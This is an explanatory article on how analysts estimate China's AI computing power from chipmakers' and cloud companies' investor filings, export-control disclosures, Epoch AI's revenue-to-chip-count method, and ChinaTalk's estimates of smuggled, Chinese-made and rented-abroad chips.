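# What corporate investor disclosures reveal about rival nations' AI compute

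## What companies disclose and how it bears on computing power

AI compute, or computing power, is the capacity of the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models. A country's compute roughly limits how large a model its companies can train and how many people they can serve with it. China, the main rival of the United States in AI, publishes few figures that outsiders can compare with anyone else's. Analysts therefore estimate its compute from other evidence, much of it from investor disclosures, which are what chipmakers, cloud companies and their suppliers tell current and potential shareholders.

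The question matters most to the US government, which has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 and can't judge whether the restrictions work without some idea of how much compute China has anyway. That is why the newsletter ChinaTalk published *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tried to count every chip that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled, made or rented. It estimates the total at the equivalent of about 2.8 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, had a broader purpose in building *AI Chip Owners*, a database of who holds the world's AI chips. Its notes to the database cite the strategic importance of compute for AI progress and for AI's effects on society.

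A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That total could mean 0.8 million H100s if officials counted operations on 8-bit numbers, or 1.6 million if they counted operations on 16-bit numbers, because a chip does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second.

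Company documents seem to be better evidence than many other sources because someone is legally responsible for them and they come out on a regular schedule. ChinaTalk is most confident in its count of foreign chips that China bought legally, about 460,000 H100-equivalents, because the sellers are public companies. But companies mostly report amounts of money, so analysts have to divide by an estimated price to get the number of chips.

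### Adding up unlike chips

A chip count is of little use by itself, since one chip may do seven times the arithmetic of another. The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which expresses everything as a number of Nvidia H100s:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

In Epoch AI's example, Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch uses 16-bit speed for chips that cannot work in 8 bits. The H20, which Nvidia weakened to stay within US export limits, does about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second against the H100's 1,979 trillion, a ratio of 0.15. ChinaTalk therefore counts an estimated 1.5 million H20s as 224,000 H100e.

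That conversion is reasonable for training models, but it considerably understates the H20's value for running them, which is called inference. To produce each word, the chip has to read the model's weights (the billions of numbers fixed in training) from memory, and it spends much of its time waiting for them. During that wait, its peak arithmetic speed hardly matters. The H20 has more memory than the original H100 and reads it faster, and ChinaTalk judges it arguably the better of the two for inference. Counting each H20 as one H100 would put China's legal foreign purchases at about 1.7 million H100e, compared with ChinaTalk's 460,000. The lower number is the better guide to what China can train, and the higher one to how many users it can serve.

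H100e also doesn't account for how quickly chips exchange data, which matters when thousands of them train one model together. Nvidia's H800, another chip for the Chinese market, was slower at this than the H100 but matched it in arithmetic, so the two are identical in H100e. A peak figure on a specification sheet also doesn't show how a chip performs in use, which ChinaTalk regards as an open question for Chinese chips in particular. Still, nobody has a better unit that works for every chip, and most published estimates use H100e or something close to it.

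### The documents, and who answers for them

Annual reports are the most thoroughly checked investor disclosures. Every company with shares on the New York, Hong Kong or Shanghai exchanges must publish one, and an outside accounting firm audits the financial statements in it. The auditor reads the rest of the report, including descriptions of the business and its risks, mainly to see that it does not contradict those statements. The sentences most useful for estimating compute are often in this less thoroughly checked text. For instance, Nvidia (2026) told investors in a passage on government regulation that it had made only about $60 million from H20s sold to China under licences granted in August 2025. The auditors themselves have also not always been open to full inspection, since until 2022 US inspectors could not fully examine the firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York.

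Quarterly results come out sooner than annual ones but are checked less thoroughly. In the United States, the auditor reviews them by questioning management and looking for anything unusual, but does not audit them. Mainland Chinese exchanges require reports for the first quarter, the half-year and the third quarter, which are usually unaudited. Hong Kong's main board requires only half-year and annual results, and US rules do not require quarterly accounts from foreign companies. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu therefore publish their quarterly figures by choice, including the capital spending (money for servers, chips, buildings and land) that outsiders watch for signs of new compute.

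After publishing results, executives usually hold an earnings call and take questions from financial analysts. Nobody checks their remarks beforehand, and the only legal restraint on them is the general law against deceiving investors. The remarks do cover subjects that the accounts omit. In November 2023, a month after the US tightened its chip controls, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the company's forecast would have been higher without the new rules (Fortune, 2023) and that it was too early to predict what replacement chips might earn. Outsiders could tell from this that the rules were expected to reduce Chinese purchases, but not by how much.

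That forecast was guidance, a company's own public prediction of its revenue, spending or capacity. Guidance is voluntary in New York and Hong Kong, but mainland exchanges require it in some cases, such as when a company expects its annual profit to rise or fall by half or more. No auditor examines it. Since 1995 US law has protected forecasts from most shareholder suits if the company attaches proper warnings, which is why filings contain so many of them. Nvidia (2022) warned in one quarterly report that actual results "may be materially different from what we expect". The assumption behind a forecast is sometimes more informative than the forecast itself. In November 2026 Nvidia predicted revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the filing, records that Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre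 compute in China.

A company must issue a notice when something important happens between its regular reports. In the US, it has four business days for most events on the regulator's list. Hong Kong requires companies to disclose inside information as soon as reasonably practicable, and mainland Chinese law requires them to do so immediately. These short deadlines reduce accuracy, and no auditor reviews a notice before publication, so its figures tend to be provisional.

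The listing prospectus, which a company publishes when it first sells shares to the public, is the most informative disclosure about computing power. It usually includes three years of audited accounts and often gives details that annual reports omit, such as units shipped, prices, and the largest customers' names or shares of sales. The banks managing the sale must investigate the company, and the exchange or regulator questions the company before approving the listing. The Shanghai exchange publishes its questions and the company's answers. ChinaTalk expects the prospectuses of Chinese chip designers to show much more clearly how many chips they can make.

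In the United States, an executive who wilfully certifies a false annual or quarterly report faces up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine. The company can face action from its shareholders and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, and an omission can be enough to mislead investors. In 2017 cryptocurrency miners were buying chips that Nvidia sold for gaming, and the company had information that this was a significant factor in its growth. The SEC found that two of its quarterly reports that year misled investors by omitting this. Nvidia settled in 2022 for $5.5 million, without admitting the findings, in a quarter when its revenue was $6.7 billion. Nobody disputed the revenue figure in the 2017 reports, but investors didn't know who was buying the chips and what for. A person trying to count China's chips lacks much the same information.

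Under Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Ordinance, anyone who knowingly or recklessly publishes false information likely to make people trade shares faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to HK$10 million. Companies that withhold inside information can be fined up to HK$8 million. In mainland China, under the Securities Law as revised in 2019, a company is fined between 1 million and 10 million yuan (at most about $1.5 million) for a false periodic report, and the individuals responsible are fined up to 5 million yuan each. The fine for selling shares on a false prospectus can equal the whole sum raised. Prison terms run up to ten years for false reports and fifteen for a fraudulent share sale. In all three places the penalties fall most heavily on specific statements in formal documents, while a court could hardly find a vague remark false, such as an executive telling analysts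 that chip supply is "adequate".

### Who discloses in China

The companies that spend most visibly on AI in China are public. Alibaba and Baidu trade in New York and Hong Kong, and Tencent trades in Hong Kong. The chip designer Cambricon trades in Shanghai, and SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, trades in Shanghai and Hong Kong. Several smaller chip designers listed more recently, with Moore Threads and MetaX listing in Shanghai in December 2025 and Biren and Iluvatar in Hong Kong in January 2026.

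ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, is one of two very large companies missing from that list. It is private and does not have to publish accounts, so what outsiders know of its spending comes largely from press reports. This is a serious gap because the biggest variable in ChinaTalk's estimate of the chips that China rents abroad is a single cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the US company Oracle. Oracle is publicly traded, but it does not have to disclose how many chips serve one customer.

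Huawei is owned by its employees and has no listed shares, but it publishes an annual report with audited accounts. The report breaks down revenue by line of business and includes sales of Ascend AI chips in a much larger figure. ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei has supplied about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e that Chinese designers have produced, more than three-quarters. Huawei therefore matters most to the total, but its published accounts are the least useful for estimating it.

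Some of the gaps may close. ChinaTalk's count includes an estimated 470,000 chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, which would make T-Head the second-largest Chinese supplier. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026, Fortune) reports that Alibaba plans to list T-Head in Hong Kong, which would require a prospectus.

### Export controls and the disclosures they force

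US export controls require a seller to get a government licence before shipping certain goods to certain places or customers. They determine which chips China can buy, and a company that loses sales because of them may have to tell its investors.

An early example came in 2022. On 24 August, Nvidia published its revenue forecast for the quarter. Two days later, the US government told it that exports of its A100 chip and forthcoming H100 to China and Russia would require a licence, effective immediately. In its next quarterly report, Nvidia told investors that the forecast had included about $400 million in potential sales to China that the requirement might affect, equal to about 6% of the previous quarter's revenue. The figure was Nvidia's own estimate of how much Chinese buyers might spend on the restricted chips in one quarter, and the company would have had little reason to publish it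 without the government's notice.

The $400 million figure Nvidia disclosed in August turned out to be a poor measure of how much compute China lost. On 1 September, a day after Nvidia made the news public, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022) reported that the government had authorised the exports Nvidia needed to go on developing the H100. In November, on Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2023 Earnings Call*, executives told analysts that other products had largely made up for the restricted ones that quarter.

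The main steps since then:

- October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, issued its first general rule on 7 October, which BIS (2023) describes as covering advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking. The limits on chips combined arithmetic speed with the speed of links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links.
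- October 2023. BIS tightened the thresholds and caught both of those chips. It also extended the licence requirement to sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, a point that BIS (2026) had to remind exporters of in May 2026. Nvidia responded with the H20.
- April 2025. On 9 April the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence as well. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter before that date, a further $2.5 billion that it could not ship, and a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments that had lost their market.
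- January and February 2026. In BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency moved applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. An H200 counts as a full H100e, so this was a large change on paper. In February the government licensed small amounts for specific customers. By the time of its annual report Nvidia had earned nothing from the licence and did not know whether China would let the chips in.
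- November 2026. A rule in force from 19 November reached chips in data centres outside China that Chinese companies use over the network.

When it announced the last of these, BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop companies from getting round the existing controls through remote access in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre supplying "significant" compute to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or in Macau. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US.

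"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, in one data centre or across several that work as one. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 (1,979 × 8), so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That is a small cluster by current standards, and any data centre where a Chinese company trains a leading model would be well over it.

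Tencent and Alibaba reported results that same week, and analysts asked about the rule on both calls. According to Ganglani, Tencent's strategy chief, James Mitchell, saw no impact on its cloud business because it mainly runs finished models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, admitted that the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer to train. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that T-Head's current chips could already train very large models, but that cloud revenue growth might slow to between 30% and 45%. Neither company gave a chip count, at home or abroad. Of these remarks, investors will be able to check only Wu's growth range against later accounts.

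## The view that suppliers' filings give a usable count

Chinese cloud companies rarely say how many chips they own, so people who count chips from company accounts begin with the sellers. Nearly all the foreign AI chips China has legally bought came from Nvidia, and most of the rest came from its American competitor AMD. Both companies are listed in New York and report their sales every quarter. Dividing Nvidia's revenue from a chip model by its approximate price gives an estimate of how many it sold.

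Epoch AI has turned that division into a full method and published the code. It released its database of chip sales on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Its database of chip owners followed in April. ChinaTalk took its figures for China's legal purchases from Epoch's data, so the agreement between the two on this point is not extra evidence that the figures are right.

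Neither of them thinks filings reveal an exact count. In most of the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top is about twice the bottom, and Epoch AI says it trusts its Nvidia estimates most. The argument is that an error of this size is tolerable for the questions people actually ask. A government can still use an estimate that is off by half to tell whether China holds a twentieth or a quarter of the world's compute.

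### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue each quarter, divided into networking (the cables and switches that join chips together) and compute, which is mostly the chips themselves. Epoch AI starts from the compute figure, which was $102.3 billion of the $115.3 billion total in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Epoch then subtracts 1% to 5%, because Nvidia also counts some software and cloud services as compute. Those services brought in only about $2 billion in 2024, so an error in this adjustment would have little effect on the estimate.

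Dividing the remaining revenue between chip models is harder, since Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown. Epoch relies mainly on what executives tell analysts when results come out. They said that by January 2023 revenue from the H100 was "much higher than A100", the chip before it. Two years later they reported $11 billion in sales for one quarter from Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, and in the next quarter Blackwell made up nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue. For the Chinese market, Epoch uses China's share of Nvidia's sales, which was 19% of data-centre revenue while the A800 and H800 were legal and about 13% of revenue in 2024, when Nvidia was selling the H20 there.

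The division between models matters because some provide more compute per dollar than others. At the middle of Epoch's price ranges, a billion dollars buys about 34,000 H100e of H800s and about 13,000 H100e of H20s. Someone who saw only that Nvidia's Chinese revenue had held up after the H800 ban could easily miss that each dollar was buying less than half as much training capacity as before.

Nvidia has not published list prices for its recent AI chips, so Epoch uses press reports and analysts' estimates to set a price range for each model and year. Epoch groups the H100 and its successor, the H200, under their generation's name, Hopper, and gives a 2024 range of $25,000 to $32,000. The underlying reports differ considerably. CNBC reported in spring 2024 that analysts generally put the H100's price between $25,000 and $40,000, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put it at $20,000 to $23,000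 by September.

Some of the disagreement is about what the price includes. Nvidia sells some of its chips in complete servers, which bring in more revenue per chip than bare chips do. Epoch thinks this extra revenue is probably well under 30% of revenue across all sales, because companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most servers themselves, and it sets its price ranges wide enough to allow for the difference.

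These steps can be run by hand for a single year. Nvidia's compute revenue for the year to January 2025 was $102.3 billion. Taking off 3% for software and cloud leaves about $99 billion. Hopper chips were about 80% of sales, or $79 billion. At $28,200 each, the middle of Epoch's range, that makes 2.8 million chips. Epoch estimates about 2.7 million for 2024.

A single calculation like this hides how uncertain each input is, so Epoch uses a Monte Carlo estimate. A computer picks a hardware share, a division between models and a price for each chip at random from their assumed ranges, then works out the number of chips. It repeats this thousands of times with new values. Epoch reports the middle result as its estimate and the 5th and 95th percentiles as the range. This range is narrower than one made by combining all the lowest inputs and then all the highest, because it's unlikely that every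 input is wrong in the same direction. But it is only as reliable as the assumed input ranges, which are a matter of judgement. For one Blackwell system, Epoch calls its own price range "a somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower one.

### Assigning the chips to owners

The calculation so far gives the number of chips Nvidia sold, and a separate one is needed to work out who bought them. For American buyers, it relies on shares of revenue. Nvidia told investors several times in 2024 and 2025 that large cloud companies accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half between companies using analysts' estimates, with 21% for Microsoft, for example, and checks the result against each company's capital spending.

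Large buyers also pay less per chip, so their share of the chips is a little higher than their share of the revenue. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, the correction is:

chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

If *h* is 50% and *d* is between 5% and 10%, the result is between 1.03 and 1.06, and Epoch raises the big companies' chip counts accordingly.

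Counting China's chips from filings takes much less of this work, which is probably the best argument for doing it. American companies had no reason to want the weakened A800, H800 and H20, so Epoch can treat almost all of them as sold to China without estimating anyone's share.

The known exception, which Epoch ignores, is small. Nvidia sold about $500 million of H20s to a customer outside China. At $10,000 to $13,000 each, that would be 38,000 to 50,000 chips, or at most 7,500 H100e.

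### The H20, worked through

The best figure is the $4.6 billion of H20 sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter in which the April 2025 licence rule took effect. An analyst can skip the first two steps with this figure because it includes no software or other chips.

Only the price is left to estimate. Reuters had reported $12,000 to $15,000 per card in February 2024, and the trade site TechPowerUp gave $12,000 that July. Epoch AI uses $10,000 to $15,000 for 2024 and a slightly lower range, $10,000 to $13,000, for 2025. The calculation is then:

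- At $13,000 each: $4.6 billion ÷ $13,000 = about 354,000 chips
- At $10,000 each: $4.6 billion ÷ $10,000 = 460,000 chips

Each H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, so this comes to about 53,000 H100e at the higher price and 69,000 at the lower one. At $11,400, the middle of Epoch's range, the total is about 404,000 chips, or 60,000 H100e.

The rule stopped Nvidia from shipping $2.5 billion of H20s to China that quarter. By the same division, that is roughly 192,000 to 250,000 chips, or 29,000 to 37,000 H100e.

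Each of these steps is simple arithmetic, and the only real doubt is whether the price was nearer $10,000 or $13,000. Few figures for China's compute are as firm, but this one covers less than three months of sales. No such figure exists for the H20s sold during 2024, so Epoch has to estimate their number from China's share of Nvidia's revenue.

An outside estimate gives the 2024 number some support. In February 2025 Reuters reported that analysts put the year's H20 shipments at about a million, worth over $12 billion. Adding the 404,000 from early 2025 gives 1.4 million. Epoch's data have China buying a total of 1.5 million H20s, some of them in January 2025, which neither the analysts' figure nor the 404,000 covers. The totals agree well, but the analysts' count is independent of Epoch's only to the extent that their price is. Their figures imply about $12,000 per chip, almost exactly the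 middle of Epoch's range for that year.

### Testing the method on Nvidia

In late 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, disclosed figures that can be used to check the counts. He said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell chips by October, excluding China. Epoch AI reads the second figure as 3 million chips, because each Blackwell chip contains two pieces of silicon and Huang was counting the pieces. Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells over the same period.

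The model was therefore about 8% too high on Hopper and 15% too low on Blackwell. Its total for both generations was 6.84 million chips against 7 million, only 2% too low, but this makes the method look more accurate than it is because the two errors offset each other. They offset less in computing power, where the model was about 7% too low, because a Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times as many operations as an H100.

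Epoch's explanations are that it may have credited Hopper with revenue that belonged to Blackwell, set the Blackwell price too high, or overlooked sales of cheaper Blackwell models. Rounding can't be the reason, since 2.5 million Blackwells would be 5 million pieces of silicon and Huang said 6 million. If the revenue is right, the average Blackwell must have sold for about 15% less than Epoch assumed.

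I would put more weight on the Blackwell result than on the Hopper one, even though it is worse.

The Blackwell prices came from analysts, but Epoch adjusted its Hopper prices partly in response to Huang's disclosure. Huang had also said that the 4 million Hoppers brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch attributed $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper, which would have meant 5 million chips at that price. It settled on prices nearer $30,000, which bring the count back towards 4 million, so the match with Huang's figure is not fully independent evidence for the count.

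Huang's figures also left out China, so they can't be used to check the counts of H20s, H800s or A800s. They do show that dividing Nvidia's revenue by reported prices gives a number within about 15% of the true count when the revenue and the mix of models are roughly known. It seems reasonable to expect similar accuracy for the H20, whose price range is no wider than Blackwell's.

### Testing it on a company that reveals more

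CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, discloses enough about what it owns to allow a different test. When it applied to list its shares in March 2025, it reported 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. It had therefore added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per new chip. Nearly all the new chips must have been Hoppers, since Blackwell had hardly begun to ship. Epoch AI calculated a similar figure, 1,454 watts per chip, from the power rating of an H100 server.

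CoreWeave reported its capacity for each quarter of 2025 (420, 470, 590 and then 850 megawatts) but not its chip counts, so Epoch inferred them. Epoch assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of models as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and switched the chips on between about five weeks and three months after Nvidia booked the sale. It also assumed that each B200, the first main Blackwell model, used about 2,100 watts and that its successor, the B300, used about 2,260. Epoch estimated that CoreWeave added roughly 247,000 chips during the year and had 497,000 in total by the end of it, equal to 781,000 H100e.

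Epoch then estimated how much revenue a company with that many chips should have earned in 2025. Assuming rates of $2 an hour for a Hopper and $3 for a Blackwell, with customers renting 80% of the available hours, it arrived at $4.93 billion, with a range of $4.65 billion to $5.23 billion. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

The match is encouraging, but the rental prices and the 80% are round numbers, and the calculated revenue changes in proportion to them. If customers had rented 70% of the hours, the same chips would have earned $4.3 billion. A check based on electricity may be better. Epoch estimates that a large data centre in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, holds 864 H100e per megawatt. At that density, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would hold 734,000 H100e, 6% below the estimate being checked.

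The megawatts also limit how wrong the chip count can be. CoreWeave added 490 megawatts in 2025, enough for 333,000 Hoppers or 217,000 B300s, and any mix of models must fall between those two counts. Because the calculation starts from electricity, it tests Epoch's mix of models and its conversion to H100e, but it does not test prices. The same check isn't yet possible for Alibaba or Tencent, because neither gave a chip count with its November 2026 results.

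### What the method gives for China

ChinaTalk adds up China's legal purchases of foreign chips as follows:

| Chip | Maker | Number bought | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| MI250X | AMD | 3,000 | 600 |
| A800 | Nvidia | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | Nvidia | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| MI308X | AMD | 32,500 | 21,500 |

The total is a little over 460,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000, which is narrow for this subject.

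The rows are not equally reliable. The simplest is the one for AMD's MI308X, its competitor to the H20. AMD disclosed $390 million of sales to China in 2025, which is exactly 32,500 chips at Epoch's assumed price of $12,000. The H20 row is nearly half of the total and rests partly on the disclosed $4.6 billion.

The H800 and A800 rows are less reliable because Nvidia never gave separate revenue for either chip, so Epoch inferred both figures from how much Chinese customers were spending at the time. Prices were also harder to determine. One report had H800s selling for $35,000 to $69,000, but Epoch doubts that the top of that range was typical and uses $25,000 to $35,000.

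The A100 row is the weakest and, according to ChinaTalk, the main reason the overall range is so wide. Nvidia sold the chip worldwide before the October 2022 controls, so the model doesn't show who bought it. Epoch assumes that Chinese customers bought 10% to 20% of them. Its series begins in 2022, two years after the A100 came out, so the earliest purchases seem to be missing. Including them would raise the total, though many of those chips must be near the end of their working lives.

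Later disclosures have barely changed the total. Nvidia sold about $60 million of H20s under the August 2025 licences. That is between 4,600 and 6,000 chips, or less than 1,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that companies based in mainland China, whether or not they are state-owned, owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

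A press report quoted in chipbriefing's *Weekly* gives Epoch's estimate that China held about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024. Despite this nearly fivefold rise, China's share fell because holdings elsewhere grew faster. Over roughly the same period, the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63% to 71%, according to Epoch AI. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, calculates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

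Only about a third of the 1.16 million, the roughly 400,000 H100e that Epoch AI attributes to Nvidia's official sales, comes from dividing a supplier's revenue by a price. Most of the rest is Huawei's. Epoch relies on outside analysts for that part because Huawei does not report chip revenue separately. The dataset also omits the smaller Chinese chip designers. Adding the 200,000 or so H100e that ChinaTalk attributes to them would raise China's share to nearly 7%, but China would still have only a small fraction of what the American companies own.

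The share is probably more reliable than the count. If Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's prices across the board, it has undercounted both American and Chinese buyers' chips, and the ratio between them hardly changes. Epoch makes the same point about comparing any two owners, whose ranges can overlap even when there is little doubt about which has more.

### Nvidia's position in November 2026

Nvidia's latest results give little basis for counting China's AI compute. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia earned $107.6 billion from data centres, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre compute in China in its $130 billion forecast for the following quarter.

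The November results do help with one part of Epoch's method. secwatch.observer lists $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue as from "Hyperscale" customers, meaning the largest cloud companies. This is 56% of the total, within the 50% to 60% range that Epoch had pieced together from executives' remarks.

Nvidia's forecast assumes zero revenue from China, but it has a margin of 3% either way, or $3.9 billion. At Epoch's 2025 price for Hoppers, $22,000 to $30,000, that would buy between 130,000 and 177,000 H200s. Each counts as one H100e, so sales of that size would add about a third to all the compute China has bought legally while staying within what Nvidia treats as ordinary forecasting error. Investors would not notice those sales in the total and would depend on Nvidia to disclose them.

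The detailed quarterly report, where such a mention would normally appear, was also late. Nvidia usually files it on the day of the results, but this time it said it would file in "the coming weeks" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*).

One set of shipment figures is hard to reconcile with the idea that Nvidia's Chinese sales have stopped. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment firm's summary of a Reuters report, reports that the market research company IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped into China in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year before. That would put the first half of 2025 at about 1.2 million, roughly three times the number of H20s that Nvidia's $4.6 billion in sales could account for. IDC may be counting a wider class of products, or chips that reached China through other countries.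 Until someone explains the gap, it is a reason to treat Epoch's figures as a count of the main chips that Nvidia officially sold to China, and not necessarily of the Nvidia chips in China.

### When the method works

Dividing revenue by price works best when the seller reports the chip's revenue separately. AMD reports a single data-centre figure that combines AI chips with ordinary server processors, so for most quarters Epoch AI has to guess how much belongs to each. For the first quarter of 2025, it put AI chips at between 35% and 45% of $3.67 billion. Prices are also uncertain. An MI325X, one of the chips AMD was selling then, might have cost anything from $10,000 to $20,000. Together, these ranges give a highest chip count about two and a half times the lowest.

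Timing also affects the count, although less for a running total than for a single quarter. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, often a server builder, and it can take weeks or months more before the chips are running in a data centre. A recorded sale is evidence that somebody took delivery of a chip, but not that the chip is in use or that the first buyer kept it.

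For China, the method has depended mainly on chips that Nvidia made only for that market. The H20 was one of these, and Nvidia disclosed revenue from it for its last months on sale. The H200, whose sale to China US policy now allows case by case, is a standard chip sold worldwide. If China starts buying it in quantity, the revenue will go into the same total as sales to everyone else, and analysts will be able to count the chips only if Nvidia reports its Chinese sales separately.

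## The view that most of China's computing power lies outside the filings

Nvidia's accounts record a chip when Nvidia sells it. If someone later ships that chip to China illegally, or a data centre in Malaysia rents it to a Chinese company, the accounts still show an ordinary sale to a customer elsewhere. Huawei's chips do not appear separately in anyone's accounts. The case against relying on filings is that these gaps add up to more than the filings show. ChinaTalk has put a number on each:

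| Where the compute comes from | H100e | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million | 100% |

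The share of China's compute that lies outside the filings depends on how many of the Chinese-made chips in the third row count as covered. ChinaTalk thinks analysts can take the numbers for these chips directly from company reports. That is fair for Cambricon, Hygon and the four smaller designers that listed recently, but by ChinaTalk's count those six have together made only about 92,000 H100e. The Huawei figure, about 700,000 H100e, comes from outside analysts by way of Epoch AI. If only the legal imports and the six listed designers' chips count, filings cover about 550,000 H100e, and 81% of China's compute lies outside them. If every Chinese-made chip counts, 52% still lies outside them.

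Grunewald (2026) later estimated, in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, that smuggled and remotely accessed chips made up almost half of China's AI compute in November 2026, which is close to the lower of those figures. Grunewald also estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US began allowing those sales, which would add less than a tenth to the first row.

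The range for the total is probably too wide. Its ends match the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends, so the total would reach either one only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, combining them as the square root of the sum of their squares gives roughly 2.2 million to 4 million. ChinaTalk, however, is confident of the total only to within an order of magnitude, and it has not subtracted chips that have burned out.

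### ByteDance and Huawei

Huawei's chips make up a quarter of ChinaTalk's chip total. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus Explained* also added up what big Chinese technology firms were investing, but left out Huawei and ByteDance, the two large unlisted companies, because neither had disclosed the data. The investment total was therefore too low by an unknown amount. The companies it could count, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, were on course to spend more than 130 billion yuan (about $18 billion) between them in 2024.

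ByteDance may well spend more than those three did. Aesop Academy (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, put its capital spending at roughly $25 billion in 2025 and said it was considering up to $70 billion for 2026. Outsiders have no ByteDance document to check either figure against, and that is unlikely to change soon. The company reportedly made about $50 billion in profit in 2025 and plans to pay for most of the expansion itself, so it has little need to go public and publish a prospectus.

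### How analysts estimate smuggled chips

Nobody reports smuggled chips to investors, so estimates of their number rest on journalism and court cases. The later estimates build on one for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) cites six news outlets that had independently found evidence of large-scale smuggling. CNAS multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles in a year to get a median of 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90% range from 17,500 to 780,000.

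The range is wide almost entirely because the number of chips per seller is uncertain. Epoch AI, using CNAS's figures, assumes 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The geometric midpoints are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, which multiply to about 118,000 chips. A few dozen more or fewer sellers would not change the estimate much. But reporters spoke to only some of the sellers, and nobody knows whether the typical one moves a few hundred chips a year or several thousand.

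ChinaTalk took the CNAS median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and counted each as a full H100, reasoning that smugglers would not bother with weaker models. CNAS had assumed that about a third were older A100s, which would make the total closer to 100,000 H100 equivalents.

ChinaTalk ran its own Monte Carlo simulation for 2025, which first gave a median of 240,000 H100e. After US prosecutors charged people at the server maker Supermicro over the diversion of about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers, ChinaTalk raised the lower bound on smuggling, and the median rose to 312,000.

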